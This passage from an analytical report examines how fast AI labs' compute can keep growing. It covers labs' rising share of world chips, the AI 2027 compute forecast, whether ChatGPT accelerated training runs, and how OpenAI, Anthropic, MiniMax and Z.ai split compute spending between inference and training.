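| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

Under the lower estimate of 12 million, the five labs had about half of the chips. The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain, because those companies also use their chips to serve cloud customers and to choose posts, videos and advertisements. The remaining chips probably go to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and uses outside language, such as image generation and biology.

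You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 15% to 20% of the world's compute. Their share has been growing, because OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's in 2025, and You thinks Anthropic's probably grew faster still. So the labs' growth came partly from the world making more chips and partly from the labs taking a larger fraction of them.

The labs take that fraction from other users by outbidding them. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and You considers these two labs the most likely cause. Anthropic also increased its own compute, but not the world's total, by agreeing to rent a whole data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

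### How fast the remaining share runs out

A share can't rise above 100%, so this source of growth has an end. You supposes that the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while world compute triples. Their share then grows by 4 ÷ 3, or a third, each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ.

At this rate, the labs' share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The result is sensitive to how fast world compute grows. If world compute grows 2.5× a year while the labs' compute grows 4×, their share grows 1.6× a year and reaches 80% in about three years.

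| Years after the end of 2025 | Share if world compute grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100% |

The lower rate looks more realistic. Chip sales have recently grown about 2.5× a year, and the world's stock of chips can't keep tripling each year if additions to it grow more slowly. If additions keep growing at 2.5×, the stock would grow about 2.7× in 2026, and its growth would soon settle at 2.5×. By You's own estimate, world compute will grow between 2× and 3× a year if AI spending rises 70% a year.

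The slower scenario also requires very heavy investment. With price-performance improving by 1.3× to 1.45× a year, capex must grow by 2.1× to 2.3× a year for compute to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, capex would pass $18 trillion in 2030. The five years of headroom in the middle column therefore depend on spending of the kind that the ceiling argument rules out.

An acceleration would use up the headroom sooner. If the two labs grew 7× a year, they would go from 20% to 80% of world compute in 16 to 20 months. They may also have to stop well short of 80%, because long-term contracts tie up much of the world's capacity and Google and Meta have their own labs to supply. If the limit were 50%, OpenAI and Anthropic, growing 4× a year, would reach it in about two years if world compute grew 2.5× a year, or in a little over three if it tripled each year.

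Once the labs can't raise their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. For both to keep growing 4× a year, capex would have to rise each year by 4 divided by the yearly improvement in price-performance. That is 2.7× a year with Epoch AI's recent measurement of 1.49×, or 3.1× with You's figure of 1.3×. From $1 trillion, which is already almost 1% of world output, three years of such growth would bring annual capex to between $20 trillion and $30 trillion.

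The increases would probably also have to start from a higher level. If capex grows 70% a year from 2026, it will be near $2.9 trillion in 2028, when the labs' share can rise no further on the faster schedule.

You expects progress to continue even if capex went flat, because companies would keep adding chips and each year's chips would be better than the last. If the compute added each year had been growing 2.5× annually beforehand, world compute would grow about 1.9× in the first year of flat spending and 1.7× in the second. Growth would then fall towards the rate at which chips improve.

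His argument is about a lab's total compute, so it doesn't directly limit individual training runs. Grok 4's run used only about 1% of what OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year at full speed. OpenAI's private runs may be much larger, but a lab whose total compute was growing 2.5× a year could still keep its largest run growing 5× a year for some time by giving it a bigger share of the chips, leaving less for research and customers. The ceiling on total compute therefore limits the training trend only after a delay, and the length of that delay depends on how much compute labs choose to give their largest runs.

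OpenAI's plans point to slower growth in its total compute. The company forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow about 2.5× a year, down from 3×. If chips keep improving at the same rate, its compute would grow about 3.3× a year instead of 4×. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so even this slower growth would require OpenAI's suppliers to spend about $400 billion on its behalf in two years.

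### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known scenario of very fast AI progress contains the same limit. *AI 2027* imagines AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In its supplement on computing power, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, splits the growth of the leading lab's compute into the two parts that You describes:

3.4× a year ≈ 2.25× from growth in world compute × 1.5× from a larger share.

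The first part comes from chips that improve 1.35× a year and production that rises 1.65× a year. Dean expected the limits on production to be advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of memory. The second part comes from the leading lab's share of world compute, which rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027. On a logarithmic scale, the rising share accounts for a third of the growth in the lab's compute.

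Dean's forecast for compute has held up fairly well. He expected manufacturers to have produced 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and they had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading lab to have 15 million to 20 million by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's 12-gigawatt plan would come to about 19 million. Revenue and spending grew faster than he expected. He predicted that the leading lab would reach a revenue run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed $80 billion in October. He predicted that spending on AI data centres would reach $1 trillion in 2027, and it's close to that now. Revenue beat his forecast by a wide margin while compute roughly matched it, which is some evidence that money wasn't the only limit on compute.

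Dean projected that the five American labs would together use about 65% of world compute by the end of 2027. If each lab's share grew 1.5× for one more year, their combined share would reach about 98%, so by the end of 2028 they could no longer grow by taking a larger share. You's arithmetic gives the same date if world compute grows 2.5× a year. Dean also expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65× a year to about 1.25×, as AI chips take up the spare capacity of the most advanced factories. With chips still improving 1.35× a year, world compute would then grow only 1.7× a year.

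Even before that, labs in the scenario shift compute away from training runs. Training falls from 40% of the leading lab's compute in 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, while experiments rise from 4% to 35%. Dean called this part of the forecast exploratory, and it assumes AI systems that can run most of the research. If he is right about the direction, the AI systems that best justify enormous spending would also give labs reasons to spend the money on something other than a larger training run.

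### Could faster economic growth lift the ceiling?

Every version of the ceiling argument makes an exception for an economy transformed by AI. Carey wrote that compute could keep growing tenfold a year much beyond a decade only if economic output also grew about tenfold a year. You makes a similar but milder claim, that compute can keep growing 4× a year only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

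To see how much growth this takes, we can split the growth of world compute into three factors:

growth in world compute = growth in economic output × growth in AI capex as a share of output × growth in price-performance.

To keep compute growing 4× a year with price-performance improving 1.45× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.8× a year. Capex is now nearly 1% of world output. If investors were willing to raise that to 10%, the increase would cover about two years of growth at this rate. Once the share stopped rising, the world economy would have to grow 2.8-fold every year.

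No mainstream forecast of economic growth comes close to what would be needed to keep training compute on its historical trend. Sevilla and Edelman envisage growth of 10% a year by 2035, a view they know economists will find extreme. If a constant share of the economy went to AI, 10% growth would support compute growth of about 1.6× a year, and 30% growth would support 1.9×. Such economic growth would transform living standards within a generation, but training compute would still fall far below its historical trend.

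Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, judged rising AI costs unsustainable without large productivity gains, but it estimated a much lower threshold, with productivity growth of about 3% a year being enough. However, it expected the cost of a frontier model to reach billions of dollars by 2030 and the world's spending on AI hardware to pass $1 trillion only by the mid-2030s. Annual capex has nearly reached that sum already, so 3% productivity growth may no longer be enough to sustain even today's spending, let alone spending that keeps multiplying.

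AI could also raise the limit on compute growth by making chips cheaper. If capex grew 10% a year, price-performance would have to improve about 3.6-fold annually to keep compute growing at 4×. Dean's scenario includes AI systems that design chips, but he still expected only a small improvement in the average chip of 2027, from 2.2 to 2.4 times the performance of an H100 for its size. New designs need factories, which take years to build.

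Physical industries rarely grow as fast as this would require. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compares the 4× annual growth of training compute with the fastest technological expansions on record. Mobile phone adoption peaked at 2× a year, solar installation at 1.5× and genome sequencing at 3.3×. Training compute could outpace all of them because it began as a tiny part of a large chip industry, but total world compute can't do the same once AI chips are most of what the leading factories make.

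AI revenue may have a little longer to grow than the dates for the compute slowdown suggest. Another reader of Nesov's post pointed out that labs take time to learn how to use the chips they already have, and guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would slow noticeably only in 2031 or 2032. Models would keep improving in the meantime, and their revenue could grow with them. But the revenue would have to be large enough to restart growth in an industry already spending trillions of dollars a year.

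## Did compute grow faster after ChatGPT?

Sales of AI chips jumped in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, then grew more slowly. The largest training runs have grown slightly faster since the release than before it, but the difference is well within the error of the data. The available figures for lab capacity and for the largest data centres begin in 2023 and 2024, too late to compare growth before and after the release.

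### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's list of notable models includes 42 language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Of these, 21 appeared before ChatGPT and 21 after it. The first group ends with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute gives growth of 4.5× a year for the first group and 5.6× a year for the second.

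That is a difference of 0.09 powers of ten a year, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.15. Analysts usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real, and this one is about 0.6 standard errors. The yearly growth factor after ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 times the factor before it.

A few models also have a large effect on the result:

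| Change to the data | Growth before ChatGPT | Growth after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5× | 5.6× |
| Count GPT-4 as earlier than ChatGPT | 5.2× | 7.3× |
| Use an older, lower estimate for GPT-4.5 | 4.5× | 4.9× |
| Leave out xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 4.5× | 3.8× |
| Stop at August 2024 | 4.5× | 3.1× |

There is a good case for the second row, because ChatGPT's success can't have paid for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in March 2023. But the 7.3× figure then depends heavily on two models from one company, xAI. The difference is less than two standard errors in all of these versions.

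The last row may reflect a delay, because companies had to raise money, buy chips and install them before they could train anything larger. Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, remained the largest known model by training compute for 14 months. Grok 3 then used seven times as much, five months after xAI's Colossus data centre reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. If ChatGPT took two years to affect the largest runs, only four of the 42 models came late enough to show the effect.

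In 2024, Epoch AI ran a more formal test for a change in growth, using 333 compute estimates for notable AI models of all kinds released since 2010. It compared steady exponential growth with three alternatives: a change in the growth rate at some date, a sudden jump, and growth that keeps speeding up. It scored each pattern on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. It then repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. A change in the growth rate scored better than steady growth in 42% of the resamples, and a jump did so in 46%. Neither was reliably better, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

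For language models alone, steady growth scored better than a jump. The best date for a jump was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the plausible dates ran from January 2018 to November 2023. The estimate of growth after the jump was almost useless, with an interval from 3.9× to nearly 9,800× a year.

A simpler check is to extend the older trend from GPT-3, released in May 2020. At 4× a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10²⁵ when Gemini Ultra did. At 5× a year, the figures would have been 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between these projections. By July 2025, the projections would have reached about 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew by about 4.2× a year. ChatGPT came out midway through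 that period, and the record never rose above the 5× projection.

### How long an acceleration would take to show

Even a large acceleration could stay hidden in data like these for years. Suppose training compute began to grow 7× a year instead of 5×. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate would rise by

log₁₀ 7 − log₁₀ 5 = 0.845 − 0.699 = 0.146 powers of ten a year.

Detecting this requires an estimate of the growth rate with a much smaller error. For evenly spaced models, the standard error is roughly

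s ÷ (T × √(n ÷ 12)),

where n is the number of models, T is the number of years they cover, and s is the scatter, meaning how far a typical model lies from the trend in powers of ten. The 12 appears because dates spread evenly over T years have a variance of T² ÷ 12. More years help more than more models do, since the error falls in proportion to T but only with the square root of n.

To find the scatter, we can use Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which fits one line to 42 top-five language models and finds growth of 4.8× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1× to 5.6×. The quality of that fit implies a scatter of about 0.33, so a typical model lies a little more than a factor of two above or below the line. With five new models a year, the test would work out as follows:

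| Years of data | Models | Standard error | Size of the difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.05 | 3.2 |

After two years, the error is larger than the difference. Four years would be enough to detect the change about three times in five.

An acceleration would be harder to detect than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that the old rate was exactly 5× a year and that every model is independent evidence. The old rate has its own error, and some models share a training run. Four of the 21 models from before ChatGPT, for example, are versions of Google's PaLM. Growth would have had to rise from 4.5× to about 9× a year for the difference between the two halves of the actual record to reach two standard errors. Failing to find an acceleration in these data is therefore weak evidence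 that none occurred.

Revenue from coding agents began to surge around the end of 2025. If this has raised the growth of training compute to 7×, the public record might not show it until the end of 2029.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued this pattern, it would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its revenue had roughly tripled in a year.

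Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, its developer teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and behave in particular ways. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers developed new post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem before they answer.

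Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. If a run had cost $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, the developer could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Tripling the small post-training budget was also at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one, so it made sense to spend more on post-training first.

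OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Larger models take longer to test, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness in coding as "a big disaster". The company therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it in August 2025. OpenAI may also have preferred a smaller model because it costs less to run for customers.

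This is an outsider's reconstruction, but if it is right, commercial pressure made this training run smaller, because customers wanted a better coding model soon and a larger run would have taken longer. The case for acceleration assumes that a lab with more revenue will train larger models, but the lab may instead find a cheaper way to make the product its customers want.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

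GPT-5 was part of a wider change. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 in that time. The historical trend held because it is based on the models trained with the most compute, which weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used about two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

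Epoch AI expected this break from the trend to be short. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute and grows at that rate, it catches up in eight months. After that, any further increase makes the whole run much more expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders can't check the prediction without an estimate of its compute.

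### What labs stopped publishing

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. On the 5×-per-year trend, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, nearly ten times as much as Grok 4. Either growth has slowed sharply or labs have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute. The second explanation is more likely because labs have far more chips than they did in 2025, but there isn't enough public information to confirm it.

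Epoch AI earlier projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but its list of notable models has three (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4). The gap gives a rough idea of how much may be missing, as Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models from after early 2025. The dashboard figure of 5× a year covers the whole period since 2020, so several years of fairly good data can hide a recent change in either direction.

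Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores when the developer discloses neither the model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Its estimate for Gemini Ultra relied partly on this method. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. These models became dominant just as labs became more secretive. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI could conclude only that training compute had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative. Its estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in an older list to 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the list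 of notable models, and the table above shows how much this difference matters.

Secrecy also makes the remaining data less representative. xAI disclosed more about its hardware than most rivals did, so its models strongly influence the measured trend. If other labs trained bigger models in 2025 and 2026, recent growth was faster than the data show. If those labs concentrated on cheaper models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, xAI's runs make growth look faster than it was for a typical frontier lab.

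There is also no agreed rule for what to include in a model's total training compute. For example, a lab may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Counting the large model's training compute would make the smaller model's total far higher.

### Chip sales, labs and data centres

The clearest sign of acceleration is the jump in chip sales in 2023. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, so most of the jump came from higher spending and a smaller part from better chips. Nvidia's revenue growth then settled at about 70% a year.

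A surge like this changes the level of sales more than their long-run growth rate. If sales had grown 2.5× in 2023 instead of 6×, they would have ended the year at about two-fifths of their actual level. At that slower rate, they would have needed a little under 12 more months to reach the actual level, so the surge brought chip supply forward by roughly a year.

The current 2.5× is harder to compare with growth before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chip designers, so they cover less than a year before ChatGPT, and only for Nvidia. In an older Epoch AI series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3× a year since 2019. That average includes the 2023 surge, so growth before the surge was probably slower. Long-run growth in chip supply may therefore have sped up slightly after ChatGPT, but the two series measure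 different things and their growth rates are close.

Fitting one line to the whole period can also mislead analysts. Epoch AI once estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, but that figure combines the exceptional year with the slower ones after it. Treating 3.3× as the normal rate would lead analysts to expect far too many chips.

Growth may have slowed further in the latest figures, though the change isn't statistically significant. It may only reflect the lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the computing power of Google's chips shipped through Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, as Somala and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about half of what the whole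 industry sold in the last quarter of 2025.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its capacity over several years. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts) into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which means capacity grew 3.7× in 2024 and 4.5× in 2025. We can't tell whether growth really sped up in 2025, because the gigawatt figures are rounded. The 0.2 could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and rounding alone means that power capacity could have grown by as little as 2.2× or as much as 4.3× in 2024.

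Data centres have grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3× a year. Colossus 1 in Memphis had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. By November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million.

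A site that large could handle a training run large enough to stay on the historical trend. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, the run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But SpaceXAI can use the site for anything, and rents part of it to Anthropic, so the site's size doesn't show that such a run took place.

### Why the measures disagree

The different growth rates fit together better than they seem to at first:

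| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest runs | 4.5× a year | 5.6× a year up to July 2025 |
| Computing power of chips sold | No comparable figure | 6× in 2023, then 2.5× a year |
| OpenAI's power capacity | No figure | About 3× a year |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | No figure | About 4× a year |
| Largest data centre | No comparable figure | 3.3× a year since August 2024 |

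The growth of the largest run depends on the supply of chips, the share of them it uses and how long it lasts:

growth in training compute = growth in world compute × growth in the run's share of it × growth in the length of the run.

Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. If that continues and world compute grows 2.5× a year, training compute can grow 5× a year only if the largest run's share of world compute also grows by about 1.4× a year. Chip sales and training compute could therefore both stay on their separate trends for several years.

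OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than chip sales because the company has taken a larger share of the world's chips, but its training runs haven't grown in proportion. The training compute of its largest released model grew tenfold in about two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or 3.2× a year. Its total computing capacity grew around 4× a year over nearly the same period, and GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI used the additional capacity mostly to run experiments and serve customers.

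The largest single site is an imperfect guide to the largest training run. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. As this becomes more common, the largest run could outgrow the largest site. The reverse can also happen if a company builds a huge site mainly to serve customers.

ChatGPT increased chip sales within months, but the models trained on those chips appeared a year or two later. In 2023, therefore, chip sales boomed while growth in the compute of newly released models looked ordinary. A burst of demand in 2026 would likewise show up first in chip orders, then in data centres, and only later in training runs, if labs choose to use the chips for training.

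### What would have happened without ChatGPT

A steady trend doesn't show that products had no effect, because growth might have slowed without them. To measure ChatGPT's effect, we would need to compare actual compute growth with growth in a world where OpenAI never released it.

Growth in training compute had slowed before, around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Labs could have met a similar obstacle after GPT-4, when scaling further required more money than a research group without customers could easily raise.

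Suppose that without ChatGPT, spending on training would have doubled each year after 2022 instead of growing 3.5×. If price-performance improved by 1.45× a year, training compute would have grown 2.9× a year, or about 24-fold over three years, compared with 125-fold on the historical trend. ChatGPT would then have made the largest run about five times larger, even though the measured growth rate stayed at 5× a year.

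There is some evidence that ChatGPT's success made compute grow faster. Chip sales surged after its release. xAI, which trained the largest known model, was founded in 2023 and relied more on investors than customers, so the excitement that followed ChatGPT probably helped pay for its training runs. In this way, one company's successful product could speed up compute growth by attracting investment to other labs.

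On the other hand, compute grew 4.5× a year from 2020 to 2022, when language models earned almost nothing. OpenAI spent more than three times its reported 2022 revenue on training GPT-4. Labs and their backers were willing to pay for larger training runs before they had a popular product. It is uncertain how much more they would have spent without one, because their willingness to spend $100 million on one model is only weak evidence that they would have spent billions.

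Biology models offer a rough comparison, since no biology product has had success comparable to ChatGPT's. The largest biology model on Epoch AI's list in June 2024 used about 15 times as much training compute as the largest in July 2022. The record for language models rose nearly 19-fold over the same period. The similar growth might mean that better chips and larger clusters would have kept compute growing in both fields without ChatGPT. But biology labs may also have benefited from the money that ChatGPT attracted to AI, and each record depends on only a few models.

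The counterfactual will get harder to judge as training runs approach their maximum useful length. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months is rarely worthwhile, and that leading runs could reach this limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. To stay at 5×, labs would have to increase the computing power behind each run much faster than they do now. Product revenue could pay for that increase, in which case it would raise compute growth without pushing it above the historical trend.

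If products have kept training compute on its historical trend in this way, a long stall in revenue could cause compute to fall below that trend. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 is therefore relevant even to people who never expected compute growth to speed up.

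## How much of the money goes to training?

More revenue usually means more customers, and a lab serves them with the same chips it could use for training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" both to train and to deploy its models. If a lab's sales double but every new chip goes to serving customers, its largest training run doesn't grow.

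A lab's compute budget divides into inference and R&D. The R&D part pays for experiments, the generation of training data, models the lab never releases, and final runs, which are the training runs that produce released models. The historical trend counts only final runs, so the money that matters for it is

spending on final runs = total compute spending × R&D's share of the total × final runs' share of R&D.

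Revenue can raise total spending a great deal while either share falls.

### OpenAI's budget in 2024

The fullest breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024:

| Part of the budget | Spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Experiments, data generation and unreleased models | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |

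The totals for inference and R&D come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure. The assumption makes little difference to the result. Final training runs come to about 12% of R&D compute without the doubling, and about 8% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years.

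Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $375 million, or most of the $500 million. For the other models, Epoch AI started from training compute and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

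Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Training GPT-4o probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the final run cost about $28 million.

OpenAI's own figure for "training", $3 billion, is six times Epoch AI's estimate for final runs. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separated training from research, but its training category probably included many preparatory runs. Treating the $3 billion as the cost of OpenAI's released models would overstate their cost several times over.

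The breakdown also understates the compute used to serve OpenAI's models, because it leaves out what Microsoft spent running them in its own products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind models sold through its cloud partner, whereas Anthropic does. If OpenAI had paid for that compute, inference would have taken a larger share of its 2024 budget.

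The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to inference rose sharply in 2025. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. By the projection mentioned earlier, about $9 billion of this went to R&D, which leaves about $8 billion for inference. R&D spending grew 1.8× in a year, while inference spending more than quadrupled. Of the $10 billion that OpenAI added to its compute budget, about $6 billion went to serving customers. Most of the rest probably went to experiments, since GPT-5 needed a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5.

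### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's spending in 2024 could have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using data from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. They compared a year of each company's R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the models it released one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model before releasing it. Epoch AI separately compared R&D with inference at both companies and at Anthropic.

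| Lab | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D's share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

(For the Chinese companies, the last column covers a full year that began in the second half of 2024.)

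MiniMax's final runs took a larger share mainly because of Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a slight underestimate, because the calculation removes the video models' final runs but not the experiments behind them. For language models, all three companies seem to have spent about a tenth of their R&D compute on final runs.

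Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D on final runs, since they can copy methods that worked for others. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If Denain and Wu are right, the leading labs must pay for exploration that their followers can skip, and new revenue at a leading lab is especially likely to go into experiments.

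Final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and while researchers fix errors, whereas a lab tries to keep the chips in a final run busy. If final runs take 10% of R&D spending at 40% utilisation, and everything else runs at 20%, final runs perform about 18% of the operations.

The Anthropic figures are the least certain in the table because they come from press reports of the company's projections. Epoch AI counted the reported $4.1 billion for training as R&D compute. It estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of sales.

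Anthropic's later accounts support the total. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. By the figures in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, it earned about $2 billion in the fourth quarter, a little under 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. That implies it spent about $3 billion on compute in the quarter and $7.4 billion in the year, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown. The accounts don't establish how much of this was for training.

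### Anthropic's compute spending in 2026

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million in the whole of 2023 and almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's is growing 3×. OpenAI will probably still spend more over 2026 as a whole, since Anthropic's spending for the year would total about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matched its third.

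If the share of money going to training held steady and chips kept improving at their recent rate, Anthropic's 4× annual growth would allow training compute to grow about 5.8× a year, and OpenAI's 3× would allow about 4.4×. Neither would be a clear acceleration, though Anthropic's rate comes close.

Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold, while its compute spending grew only 4.3-fold. Compute spending fell from $1.72 to 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of the new revenue therefore paid for compute that investors would otherwise have had to fund, or for other costs. This fits the view that revenue will only sustain the historical trend in training compute.

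The most recent spending figures also exaggerate the growth in computing capacity. Figures for the first half of the year in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) imply that spending grew 3.8× from the first half of 2025. The same comparison for the third quarter gives 4.8×. But about half of that quarter's spending was the $5 billion of short-term compute described earlier, for which Anthropic paid well above its long-term contract prices (Strauss and O'Reilly, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, 2026).

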